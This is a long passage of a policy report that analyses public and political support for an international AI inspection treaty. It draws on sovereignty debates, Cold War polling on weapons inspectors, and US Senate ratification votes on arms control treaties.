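The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which campaigns for a treaty and is named after the American atomic proposal of 1946, has written detailed profiles of people it hopes could influence a US–China agreement. Guerreschi, the group's president, lists Bannon among them, but this is not evidence that Bannon supports such an agreement.

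The movement is also divided inside the White House. In a January 2026 interview with Bannon, a Daily Signal reporter described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention, three of them opposed to the one that wants to accelerate AI (Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Opposing acceleration does not, however, imply support for international inspectors.

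People who oppose inspection on sovereignty grounds may find a deal between presidents easier to accept than a global institution. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a "strong international agreement" with Xi to end reckless competition over AI. It appealed to Trump's reputation as a dealmaker, which lets nationalists see the agreement as an American achievement.

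### Critics on the left

Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both attack AI as a threat to working people, as Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* notes. They differ more on foreign policy, where Sanders has talked publicly with Chinese AI experts about cooperation, while Bannon sees China as the greatest external threat to the United States.

The left also raises sovereignty objections, usually against corporate power. In 2015 Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed a Pacific trade agreement partly because it let foreign companies challenge government policies before private arbitrators, which Warren said would undermine American sovereignty. Like Bricker's supporters, Warren objected to decisions being made by people American voters could not remove.

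Left-wing critics might therefore accept public inspectors who restrain AI companies, but oppose an agency that hired heavily from those companies or protected too many of their secrets. The concessions that would reassure industry and national security officials could lose support on the left.

For now, both groups have domestic causes that are easier to explain than a treaty. Axios reported on a May 2026 poll of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI laboratories. Forty-nine percent supported a moratorium on building data centers and 16 percent opposed one. An inspection agreement would do little for the supporters if their main concerns were jobs, water or electricity bills.

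### Sovereignty in Europe

Europe's populist right has opposed international health rules more visibly than AI inspection. In Britain, Nigel Farage helped launch a campaign in 2024 against the WHO's growing powers. In 2025, Slovakia's nationalist government demanded that WHO members vote on the pandemic agreement, and Slovakia and Italy were among the 11 countries that abstained. Italy said it wanted to protect national sovereignty over public health.

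On AI, European populists distrust the EU as a regulator but have more confidence in the United States than other Europeans do. They might object less to an American-led inspection system than to one run from Brussels or Geneva, but their American allies oppose building any such system.

Many mainstream European politicians use "digital sovereignty" to mean less dependence on American technology. For them, sovereignty can be a reason to support international inspection rather than oppose it, because inspection could increase national control by giving European governments information about systems they rely on but do not build.

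### India's objection to unequal rules

India has refused since 1968 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires all its other members to forgo them. Indian governments call this discriminatory. The treaty also requires members without nuclear weapons, but not the five, to accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

India has accepted inspection when the rules were more equal. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every member to give up the same weapons, and destroyed its chemical arsenal under international inspection by 2009. India also lets the IAEA inspect many of its civilian reactors, under an arrangement that helped it obtain nuclear technology from abroad.

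This history suggests that India's response to an AI treaty would depend largely on how the treaty is structured. A coalition led by the United States and China could look to India like another group of powerful countries making permanent rules for latecomers. A limit on computing power might formally apply to everyone and still keep American and Chinese companies ahead, since they already have the most advanced models. Equal inspections, a role in decisions and access to the technology would address India's objection better than assurances about safety.

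### China and interference

Chinese leaders have treated noninterference in other countries' internal affairs as a principle of foreign policy since the 1950s. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups of countries. These positions leave room for international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control at the November summit.

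China's record on nuclear testing gives some idea of how it might negotiate over AI inspectors. In the 1996 talks on a complete test ban, Chinese diplomats worried that rivals would use their own intelligence to justify intrusive visits. They insisted on a high threshold for approving an on-site inspection, and the final text requires 30 votes from a 51-member council. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tested the procedure in a real dispute.

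A similar rule for AI would protect China from inspections based only on American accusations. It would also let a suspected violator avoid inspection by persuading 22 council members to withhold their votes. Automatic inspections could not be blocked this way, which gives major powers another reason to hesitate to accept them.

China also has a strategic reason to be wary of inspection. It has long argued that a country with fewer nuclear weapons has more to lose from openness, because a stronger opponent could use the information to plan an attack. Chinese officials could make the same argument about AI while China has fewer advanced chips than the United States. Both governments may therefore see equal inspections as unfair, since the United States has more secrets to lose and inspections would expose China's weaker position.

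### How many voters hold sovereignty views?

No known survey directly measures how many people oppose AI inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, but earlier results in this report allow a rough estimate for the United States. In the Gallup survey, 14 percent wanted the country to develop AI alone. In the Maryland survey, no more than 23 percent opposed the treaty with inspections. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 26 percent opposed shared standards after reading a warning about foreign influence.

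These figures suggest that 14 to 26 percent of Americans firmly reject foreign authority over AI. The true share could be smaller, because some of these people objected to regulation, cost or the chance of falling behind China. It could also grow during a campaign against a real treaty.

A much larger group holds the view weakly. Forty-nine percent of voters in the Fox News poll preferred to regulate AI without coordinating with other countries, but the question gave them only two options and offered nothing in return for cooperation. In the Maryland survey, just over half of respondents found the argument against the treaty convincing and 77 percent supported the treaty, so at least 27 percent did both (50 + 77 − 100). For these people, sovereignty is probably one consideration among several.

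The seven-country experiment also suggests that most views on sovereignty are mild, since even people who opposed losing sovereignty had almost no preference for national over international AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of left–right ideology on this choice, although Democrats and Republicans differ clearly on it in American polls. The American divide may therefore come more from party loyalties and party leaders' behavior than from a general link between conservative beliefs and support for national control.

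None of these surveys asked whether people would vote against a senator who supported inspectors. That matters because a committed minority can have more influence than a majority that cares little about the issue. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that a women's group collected more than half a million signatures for the Bricker Amendment. The signers were only about half of one percent of American adults at the time, but the group, together with veterans' groups, doctors and lawyers, helped bring a version of the amendment within one vote of passing the Senate.

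## What did the public think of inspectors during and after the Cold War?

In polls from the 1940s, 1958 and 2007, most Americans supported international inspection of weapons sites, including sites in the United States. Many supported it even though they expected Moscow to cheat. Support sometimes fell below half, for example when inspectors might learn how to build an atomic bomb, or when Russia and the United States would monitor each other's nuclear stocks. These polls are better evidence of how people react to inspection of their own country than most AI polls, which do not mention it, though the comparison with AI has limits.

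### Searching any property in any country

In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima, NORC asked Americans about inspectors who "could search any property in any country at any time" for signs of atomic bomb production. Each team would have a Russian, an Englishman and an American. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a thesis that draws on more than 500 surveys, reports support of at least 70 percent that month and 75 percent in March 1946.

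This plan was more intrusive than anything pollsters are known to have proposed for AI. Inspectors would have needed no grounds for suspicion and could have searched private property. Because it covered every country, respondents were agreeing to inspection at home as well as abroad.

In March 1946, NORC asked the 75 percent who supported inspection whether inspectors should still be able to search American property if they would find out how the United States made its bombs. More said yes than said it would be going too far, but those who said yes made up fewer than half of all respondents. The prospect of losing the secret therefore reduced support by at least 25 percentage points.

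Eberhart (1947) describes the same worry in surveys from the summer of 1946. People who knew of the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreign countries. Most of these opponents had just said that other countries could build a bomb fairly soon, but many did not see that this made the secret less valuable. Voters might guard an American lead in AI just as firmly, even if they expected it to be short.

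Americans were somewhat more willing, however, to have outsiders check their atomic plants than run them. In February 1947, October 1947 and October 1949, NORC asked whether people would favor international control of atomic energy if the United States, like every other country, had to let UN inspectors check that it was keeping its agreements. Graham puts support at 60 percent or more each time. Support was between 50 and 59 percent when the condition was that an international agency would control all American atomic factories.

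The last of those surveys was taken after President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and support for inspection held up. But wording affected the results even then. In June 1948, a Gallup question that combined international control with inspection drew more support than opposition, but not a majority.

Few people knew the details of what they were asked about. In July 1946, only 29 percent had heard of the Baruch Plan, the American atomic proposal of that year. A third of the people in the surveys that Eberhart describes could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. People who supported inspectors were reacting to a short description, as most people asked about AI inspection would be today.

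### Strict inspection and Open Skies

By 1954 both superpowers had proposed plans to outlaw nuclear weapons but could not agree on how to inspect each other's atomic material. Gallup asked Americans what to do next. According to Graham, 69 percent wanted to keep negotiating but reject any plan that did not meet American demands for strict inspection, and 13 percent wanted to give up. The majority evidently saw inspection as a condition of an agreement, not only as a burden. Gallup mentioned mutual inspection in the question but did not specify what Soviet inspectors would see in America.

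In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies," under which each superpower could photograph the other's military bases from the air. Time's *Ike's Proposal* quotes the Vatican praising the greatest power in the world for opening itself to examination. NORC asked Americans whether they approved of Soviet planes photographing American bases if American planes could do the same in the Soviet Union.

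That October, NORC also asked about teams of international inspectors visiting military bases in both countries. It asked separately whether American access to Soviet bases would make a surprise attack less likely. Respondents could therefore accept cameras but reject inspectors, or accept both while doubting that they would work. No known poll on AI separates these judgments, which matter for choosing between remote monitoring and on-site inspection.

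Eisenhower's Open Skies offer, which would have let Soviet planes photograph American bases, faded from public attention sooner than one might expect. Graham's ranking of nuclear issues by public awareness includes an October 1956 survey in which fewer Americans had heard of Open Skies than of Adlai Stevenson's call for the United States to stop testing bombs unilaterally, though Stevenson's presidential campaign gave his proposal extra publicity.

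### Evan's six-country poll

In 1958 William Evan of Columbia University studied whether ordinary people would support international inspectors and pass information to them. George Gallup's organization and its foreign affiliates conducted most of the polling. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) gives the results.

The first question was about a proposed worldwide organization that would use regular inspections to make sure "no nation, including Russia and the United States" made nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. The third was whether respondents would themselves report someone in their own country to the organization's local office.

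| Country | Favor worldwide inspection | Favor a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% |

The first question covered inspection both at home and abroad. Support was lowest in the United States and Britain, the only two of the six countries that had nuclear weapons at the time, but seven in ten people there were still in favor. In the other four countries, support averaged about 87 percent. People may be more willing to support inspection when their own country has little to inspect, which may also help explain South Africans' support for international AI rules.

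Americans were more willing to report a violation than to support the organization that would receive the report. At least 10 percent said they would report to it even though they had not endorsed it. Some may have disliked the idea of a world organization but considered secret bomb-making so dangerous that they would help anyway.

These answers are weaker evidence that citizens would report their own government. The third question referred to "someone" making forbidden weapons, and respondents could easily have imagined a criminal or a foreign agent. Few people would hesitate to report such a person, but reporting a secret program ordered by national leaders would be much harder, especially if those leaders called it essential for defense.

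Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, considers people's willingness to report their own government the most difficult requirement of a system that relies on citizens to report violations. If a treaty tells people to report but their government wants them to stay silent, they will probably do nothing. It would also be hard to give them rewards or asylum if that government was hostile. Portnoy notes that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored citizen reporting since the early proposals.

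Melman also warns against treating the answers as predictions, but points out that a secret program needs many workers and that one informer could expose it. Even if only half of the people who promised to report a violation did so, they would help inspectors a great deal. That argument is stronger for a missile factory with thousands of workers than for a small team that changes how a company trains an AI model.

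The wording of the third question suits AI companies better than it suited governments, because an engineer who reported an illegal training run might be exposing an employer rather than the country. If the government had secretly approved the run, the engineer would be exposing the country too. Evan had no comparable data from the Soviet Union, where Melman doubted that people could express political views freely enough for a poll to mean much.

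Scientists and engineers in the six countries supported the proposals more strongly than the public did. In a separate questionnaire sent to Columbia faculty in science, engineering and political science, 68 percent of those who replied said they would consider serving as inspectors for two years, and 16 percent said they would consider a permanent post. More than half of the faculty replied, but interested faculty were probably the most likely to reply.

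### From the test ban to the INF Treaty

Graham's list of poll questions on verification includes none about inspecting American sites from the more than two decades after Evan's poll. In 1981, Gallup asked about worldwide inspection that would cover both superpowers. Later questions in the list mention on-site inspection only of Soviet sites. Pollsters wanted to know whether Americans would insist on inspecting the Soviet Union, but they seem to have had little interest in whether Americans would accept Soviet inspectors in return. This is a serious gap because the INF Treaty soon brought Soviet inspectors to Utah.

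The polls on particular agreements mostly measured support for limits on weapons. The 1963 test ban, for example, had no inspectors. That August, 77 percent of Americans had heard of the treaty. Of those, 63 percent wanted the Senate to approve it and 17 percent did not. Sixty percent of the opponents said they did not trust the Russians, so distrust led only about one in ten of the people who knew of the treaty to oppose it.

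SALT II, the 1979 agreement to limit long-range missiles and bombers, was less popular. By Graham's account, it had more supporters than opponents for 18 months but never a stable majority. It relied on satellites and other remote methods for verification, so its weak support doesn't show that the public opposed inspectors. Voters who doubted that anyone could verify Soviet compliance might have preferred a treaty with more intrusive checks.

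The nuclear freeze, a proposal for both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, was far more popular. Graham's figures from a May 1982 CBS News and New York Times poll imply that 72 percent favored it and 21 percent opposed it. The pollsters then asked supporters whether they would still want a freeze if either side could cheat undetected, and asked opponents whether reliable detection would change their minds. These follow-up questions are a useful model for an AI poll because they test whether confidence in verification could change people's positions, though they do not measure whether people would accept a foreign inspector.

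### The 2007 survey of Americans and Russians

The most detailed results on inspection come from a September 2007 survey by the University of Maryland, WorldPublicOpinion.org and Russia's Levada Center. The American respondents came from a randomly selected panel whose members received internet access, while the Russians answered face to face (Kull, Steinbruner and colleagues, *Americans and Russians on Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Disarmament*, 2007). Each question went to half of the sample in each country.

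The questionnaire *Americans and Russians on International Security and Arms Control* (2007) lets readers compare several kinds of access. The table lists support first, then opposition.

| Proposal | Americans | Russians |
|---|---|---|
| Let international inspectors examine biological laboratories | 87% / 11% | 78% / 10% |
| The same, including US laboratories, after arguments on both sides | 79% / 19% | Not asked |
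| All nuclear powers share information on how many weapons and how much material they have | 75% / 22% | 52% / 24% |
| A UN agency controls all facilities that process nuclear material | 54% / 44% | Not asked |
| Russia and the United States monitor each other's nuclear stocks | 44% / 54% | 44% / 27% |

The second question in the table is one of the closest precedents for an AI inspection poll. Respondents read that foreign inspectors in American laboratories might learn things that would help their own countries in commercial biotechnology and biodefense. They also read that the United States would benefit from inspecting laboratories in countries such as Iran, North Korea, Russia and China. Respondents therefore had to choose between accepting the risk at home to gain access abroad and having neither.

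Support for laboratory inspections was 8 points lower among Americans who read these arguments than among those who answered the shorter question. The wording differed in other ways too, but a warning about lost secrets evidently did not eliminate support. Support was about the same among Republicans (81 percent) and Democrats (80 percent).

The result for nuclear stocks was very different, even though the same half of the American sample answered both questions. At least 33 percent of them must have supported inspections of American biological laboratories while opposing mutual nuclear monitoring with Russia (79 + 54 − 100). Their support for foreign access depended on the site, the partner or the purpose.

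It is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Nuclear stocks are military, and the question included a warning that sharing information with Russia could compromise American security. A rival government would also have done the monitoring instead of international inspectors. The monitoring was meant to detect thefts of weapons and material, which may have seemed less urgent than catching a country making biological weapons.

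Kull and colleagues note in their 2007 report that both publics preferred an exchange of information among all the nuclear powers to the arrangement between the two countries. This does not prove that they preferred international inspectors to Russian or American ones, because sharing numbers is less intrusive than monitoring stocks. But it suggests that an agreement in which only the United States and China inspect each other's AI facilities may be less popular than one that includes more countries. The 79 percent may be the better guide if Americans see those facilities mainly as commercial laboratories, and the 44 percent if they see them as part of the country's military strength.

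Republicans' answers suggest that inspection can be more acceptable than international control. Although 81 percent of them supported inspections of biological laboratories, only 39 percent wanted a UN agency to control nuclear facilities. The question about control included the opposing argument that such an agency would intrude too much on countries' freedom. An AI agency that could only inspect and report might therefore win more support from Republicans than one that could run or close a data center.

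Fifty-four percent of Americans thought arms control inspectors faced too many limits on what they could do, and 26 percent thought they faced too few. Respondents may have been thinking of inspections in countries such as Iran, so this does not show that they wanted inspectors to have more freedom in America. Among Russians, 24 percent thought there were too many limits, but 38 percent had no answer.

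Many Americans also misunderstood their government's position. Sixty-four percent believed that the United States favored international inspections of biological laboratories in all countries, including its own, when it opposed such a system. People who support inspection may not press politicians for it if they assume that the government already agrees with them.

In 2008 WorldPublicOpinion.org asked people in 21 countries about an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons on a timetable, with every country, including their own, being monitored. Majorities supported it in 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In Pakistan, supporters outnumbered opponents but were not a majority. The poll asked about elimination and monitoring together, and monitoring need not involve inspectors. The Chinese result is still notable because the agreement included outside checks on China,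 though people there may have followed their government's stated support for nuclear disarmament.

### Supporting treaties while expecting cheating

In June 1955, NORC asked Americans about an agreement among all countries never to use nuclear weapons, and 54 percent opposed it. Forty percent supported it but thought the United States could not count on the Soviet Union to keep agreements reached at that summer's summit, which means at least 87 percent of supporters doubted Soviet promises.

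NORC asked these people to explain. According to Graham, some expected a written agreement to come with guarantees, or thought that the Soviet Union would be more likely to keep a promise that every country had made. Others gave reasons that did not depend on trust. They said that the United States could also break the agreement if the Soviet Union did, that the agreement would show a desire for peace, or that it was better than nothing.

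A similar combination appeared in 1982. In March, 66 percent told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep its part of a nuclear weapons agreement. The poll in which 72 percent favored a freeze came two months later. If opinion changed little in between, at least 38 percent of Americans both distrusted Moscow and wanted the freeze.

The 2007 survey shows the same pattern within a single sample. In one half of the sample, 45 percent of Americans agreed that arms control agreements were not a good idea because nobody could be completely certain of compliance, while 51 percent thought verification would keep violations few and that a few minor ones were better than no limits. Yet 87 percent of the same group wanted to join an agreement with inspections of biological laboratories, so at least 32 percent rejected arms control in general but accepted a specific agreement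 with inspectors.

These results make it seem less discouraging that 74 percent of American voters have no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an AI agreement, since similar majorities distrusted Moscow during the Cold War. In four polls between August 1978 and September 1979, 64 to 71 percent of respondents said the Russians could not be trusted to keep agreements meant to relax tensions.

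Distrust of the Soviet Union gave opponents of a nuclear freeze their best argument. In April 1983, the Roper polling organization tested twelve arguments about a freeze. Forty percent of respondents found it very convincing that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep a freeze, the highest share for any argument on either side. Only 27 percent found it very convincing that neither side would know whether the other was complying. Campaigners may therefore persuade more people by saying the other side will cheat than by making technical criticisms of verification.

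In an October 1987 poll, 50 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should not sign any agreement limiting nuclear arms because the Soviets would not keep their side of the bargain, and 45 percent disagreed. Two months later, the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which provided for extensive inspections. The poll question did not mention verification, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Still, the result shows that Americans could divide almost evenly when a question mentioned only the risk of cheating.

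### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran the main nuclear weapons programs, while private companies own most leading AI facilities. Private ownership alone may not change many voters' minds, since Americans supported searches of "any property" in 1946 and inspections of biological laboratories in 2007. But owners, unlike poll respondents, have to protect their companies' trade secrets, and they can pay for campaigns to persuade other people to care about those secrets.

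Industrial managers in the 1950s also worried that inspection would expose their secrets. Melman replied that companies stay ahead by producing new knowledge, so losing particular secrets matters less than it seems. This is less reassuring for AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. The drop in support in March 1946, when inspectors might have learned how to make the bomb, is therefore more relevant to AI than the high support for inspection in general.

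AI is also part of daily life in a way that nuclear weapons never were. Inspecting an AI developer could expose people's private messages or interrupt a service they use at work, risks that inspecting a missile plant did not carry. None of the Cold War questions asked respondents to accept a risk to their own data. If AI inspectors might see such data, support could be lower than in the old polls. But daily use could also make people more interested in having the technology checked, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

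The danger of AI is less familiar to the public than the danger of the atomic bomb was. By August 1946, 98 percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and Eberhart reports that only about 1 percent said its danger was exaggerated. Americans knew that it had destroyed two cities. With AI, experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely and what form it would take, so opponents of inspection can more easily persuade voters that inspectors have nothing to look for.

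Familiarity did not make most people anxious, however. Half of Americans in 1946 said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted they were worried. Most of the unworried accepted that the danger was real but felt they could do nothing about it or left it to the government. One said the building business was too complicated to leave time for worrying about the bomb. Voters today could likewise take the risks of AI seriously and support inspection without paying it much attention.

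Graham finds that Americans were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of arms control negotiations and agreements. More news about dangerous AI might likewise increase concern without teaching people much about inspection.

Tolerance of cheating may be the Cold War attitude hardest to carry over to AI. Some Americans who supported the pledge in 1955 reasoned that the United States could abandon it if Moscow broke its word. Once each superpower had thousands of nuclear weapons, a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance much. But some experts fear a secret AI project could gain a decisive advantage before anyone discovered it. Voters who shared that fear might demand near-certain detection, even if they would have accepted less reliable detection of missiles.

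## When has public support been enough for ratification?

In the five US Senate votes compared here, public opinion was a poor guide to which treaties passed. The Senate approved New START in 2010, when most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. In 1999 it rejected a nuclear test ban that had been popular for decades. Democrats supported all five treaties almost unanimously, so the results depended on how many Republicans joined them. Strict inspection did not prevent approval of the treaty that put Soviet inspectors in Utah, which passed 93 to 5.

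### Five votes

The table covers four arms control treaties and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. "Needed" means two-thirds of the votes cast, rounded up. The INF and New START tallies come from *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's study of how presidents win approval for arms control.

| Treaty and vote | Public support | Salience | Leading opponents | Inspection |
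|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988: approved 93–5 (66 needed) | Divided before the signing: 50% against any nuclear limits with Moscow, 45% disagreed | Probably high after a summit in Washington | Jesse Helms and a few other conservatives | Each side at the other's missile sites, with some inspectors living there |
| Chemical weapons, 1997: approved 74–26 (67 needed) | 84% for, 13% against | Low | Helms, Jon Kyl | Routine and challenge inspections by an international body, including at private companies |
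| Nuclear test ban, 1999: rejected 48–51 (66 needed) | Large majorities for a test ban over decades | Familiar issue, but no good measure of its importance to voters | Helms, Kyl, Trent Lott | International visits after a suspected test, if 30 of 51 council members agree |
| New START, 2010: approved 71–26 (65 needed) | 51% to 73% for ratification | Low: 83% had heard little or nothing | Kyl | Up to 18 visits a year by each side to the other's bases |
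| Disabilities, 2012: rejected 61–38 (66 needed) | No known national poll | Low, except among some home-schooling parents | Mike Lee, James Inhofe | None; a committee of experts reviews written reports |

The two rejected treaties would have given foreign inspectors the least access to American sites. Five votes are too few to establish a rule, and presidents tend not to submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject. Still, the table does not support the idea that senators reject treaties mainly because the inspections are intrusive.

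The poll figure for the INF Treaty is the weakest evidence in the table because it measured distrust of Moscow more than opinion of the treaty.

### Counting to two-thirds

The Senate counts only the members who vote when deciding whether a treaty has enough support. Senate Democrats' *Roll Call Vote on Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* describes the requirement for the disabilities convention as two-thirds of those "present and voting". With 99 senators voting, 66 had to agree, as Human Rights Watch (2012) reported, but only 61 did, five too few.

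The absent senator, Mark Kirk of Illinois, could not have changed the result. With 100 votes cast, the requirement would have risen to 67, and Kirk's support would have brought the total to only 62.

Absences can decide a closer vote, however. A treaty with 66 supporters and 34 opponents fails, but if one opponent stays away, the same 66 votes are enough. A senator who dislikes an AI treaty but does not want to defeat it could therefore help it pass by missing the vote.

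### What the polls asked

The 84 percent support for the chemical treaty came from a February 1997 poll of 1,000 adults, released by Senator Richard Lugar, the treaty's leading Republican supporter. The question was whether the Senate should ratify a treaty that would "ban the production, possession, transfer, and use of poison gas worldwide", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public strongly favors CWC*. That wording states the treaty's goal but doesn't mention inspectors.

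Opponents wrote their own questions, including whether people would support the treaty if it let "UN inspectors" go to any site in the United States, potentially without search warrants and at some risk to business or military secrets. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the United Nations would have no part in the inspections. In April, opponents issued a press release, listed in the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-183*, announcing that a poll showed public opposition to a "flawed" treaty. Senators on both sides could therefore claim public support.

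The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that support dropped "precipitously" when people learned how intrusive and costly the treaty could be. Learning this could plausibly lower support, but the 2007 poll on biological laboratories suggests a smaller drop, since 79 percent still supported inspections after reading arguments on both sides.

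Polls on New START varied almost as much. Gallup's *In U.S., Majority Supports Ratification of START Treaty* (2010) compares three of them. Gallup described the treaty only as a nuclear arms agreement with Russia and found 51 percent for ratification, 30 percent against and 19 percent undecided. CNN told respondents that both countries would reduce their nuclear weapons, and 73 percent were in favor. When CBS News asked about the general idea of an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, support reached 82 percent.

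Finishing New START quickly was a middling priority for the public. Forty percent told Gallup that it was very important for Congress to finish work on the treaty that year, well below the share who said so about taxes or unemployment benefits. A senator who opposed the treaty could reasonably expect most voters not to notice.

The 77 percent support for an AI treaty in the 2024 Maryland survey is in the same range as these results, although the Maryland question was tougher because it mentioned inspections and came after opposing arguments. The test ban failed despite similar support, and the chemical treaty was still difficult to get approved.

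### How the chemical treaty survived

The Chemical Weapons Convention came close to defeat in September 1996, seven months before the Senate approved it. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote a last-minute letter expressing reservations, and the administration abandoned its attempt at ratification. Public support, already high, grew before the final vote, but the larger changes were in Washington, as Parachini (1997) describes in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*. Parachini coordinated the groups campaigning for the treaty, so he knew the effort well but also had a stake in how people remembered it.

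One change was that the presidential election was over, so Republicans could support the treaty without helping President Clinton win a second term. Another was a deadline, because the convention would take effect in April 1997 with or without the United States, and countries outside it would face restrictions on trade in chemicals. A treaty on AI could limit sales of advanced chips to non-members in the same way, although this would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

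The American chemical industry also campaigned for the convention, even though inspectors would visit its plants. Its support made it hard for senators to argue that they opposed the treaty to protect the industry. AI companies could have a similar influence, either for or against inspections.

The endorsements came last, and supporters counted 15 to 20 Republican senators as undecided until Dole reversed his position. Some of them waited for Majority Leader Trent Lott to announce his vote. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* records 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans in favor and 26 Republicans against. With 45 Democratic votes, the treaty needed at least 22 Republicans, so the undecided senators could have defeated it.

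The Republicans split even though the poll had found about equally high support among Republican and Democratic voters, and even though two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, had negotiated the treaty. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) reports that the chairmen of the Senate's foreign relations, armed services and intelligence committees all opposed it. Helms, who chaired the foreign relations committee, kept the treaty there for months.

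### Why the test ban and the disabilities convention failed

Parachini predicted in 1997 that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would be harder to ratify because it had no recent history of Republican support, no firm deadline and no industry campaigning for it. But he thought its popularity would make opposition awkward for Republicans seeking re-election. He also expected it to have little effect on American companies, so the fear of inspectors stealing trade secrets would not arise.

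The pessimistic part of the forecast was right. Republican leaders knew supporters lacked the votes and scheduled a vote with less than two weeks' notice, leaving little time for a campaign like the one in 1997. Only four Republicans supported the treaty (News On 6, 1999). According to Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, it was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles.

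Partisanship was only part of the explanation. Critics also doubted that monitors could detect very small nuclear tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Senators could raise similar doubts about AI, asking whether inspectors would notice a secret training run and whether the United States could defend itself against a rival that cheated and built stronger models. Voters who support a treaty's purpose may be unable to answer such questions, and they rarely press their senators to answer them.

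The disabilities convention failed even though it had prominent Republican supporters, including Dole and John McCain, both disabled veterans. Supporters said it would not change American law, and the proposed resolution of approval stated that disability policy would remain solely under American control (Congressional Record, 2012). But Senator Inhofe argued that the convention would infringe on American sovereignty, according to The Hill's *Senate rejects United Nations treaty for disabled rights in a 61-38 vote*. Senator Lee worried that the UN could stop parents from homeschooling disabled children (The Washington Times, 2012).

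The convention had no inspectors, and its committee could only make recommendations, yet critics exaggerated its threat to sovereignty. An AI inspectorate would have access to private companies, so critics would need to exaggerate less. This is discouraging for supporters of AI inspection who hope that careful drafting will satisfy people who object on grounds of sovereignty.

Sovereignty may not have been the only reason the convention failed. The Press Herald noted that 36 Republicans had promised to oppose any treaty brought up in the short session after the November 2012 election. With 99 senators voting, 34 opponents were enough to defeat a treaty, so those 36 could have defeated the convention whatever it contained. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 219* shows that 8 Republicans voted for it and 38 against.

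In both defeats, opponents probably cared more than supporters did. Parents who feared losing the right to home-school had a much stronger reason to call their senators than voters who mildly favored the convention did.

### Why hawkish presidents find approval easier

Many people believe that only a politician with Richard Nixon's anti-communist reputation could have opened relations with China in 1972 without seeming weak. Kreps and colleagues examined a version of this idea for arms control, building a mathematical model of ratification and using it to interpret the histories of four treaties, two signed by Republican presidents and two by Democrats. They treated Republican presidents as generally more hawkish, meaning more willing to pay for military strength.

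In the model, a person judges a country's military spending by adding two things:

satisfaction = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's success in competing with its rival, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the person cares about that competition. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

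Suppose both countries spend 10 percent of their resources on the military and a treaty would cut both to 5 percent. If one country cheats, it keeps spending 10 percent.

| | No treaty | Both comply | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 0.5) | 1.150 | 1.200 | 1.117 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.2) | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.017 |

A hawkish president prefers the treaty to no treaty only if the rival complies, so when one signs, senators can infer that the president expects compliance. A very dovish president prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because spending less matters more to a dove than losing the competition, so senators learn nothing about the rival when that president signs.

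A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the support of a senator who is a respected hawk and knows as much about the rival as the president does. The senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The endorsement is informative even when everyone knows what the senator received for it, because the senator would demand much more to support a treaty that seemed unsafe.

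The four cases broadly fit the model. Nixon's 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defenses each passed the Senate 88 to 2. Nixon promised the military a new submarine and bomber, but his administration had wanted them anyway. In 1979 Jimmy Carter had to bargain over SALT II with Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat who wanted the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year instead of Carter's planned 3 percent. Carter offered most of that increase and came close to success, but gave up on a vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

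The contrast is clearer in the later pair of treaties. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 agreement with Russia. Barack Obama's New START had fairly similar terms, but Obama committed $85 billion over ten years to modernizing nuclear weapons and the complex that maintains them. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with Senator Kyl, who still opposed the treaty, and they found another conservative, Bob Corker, to support it.

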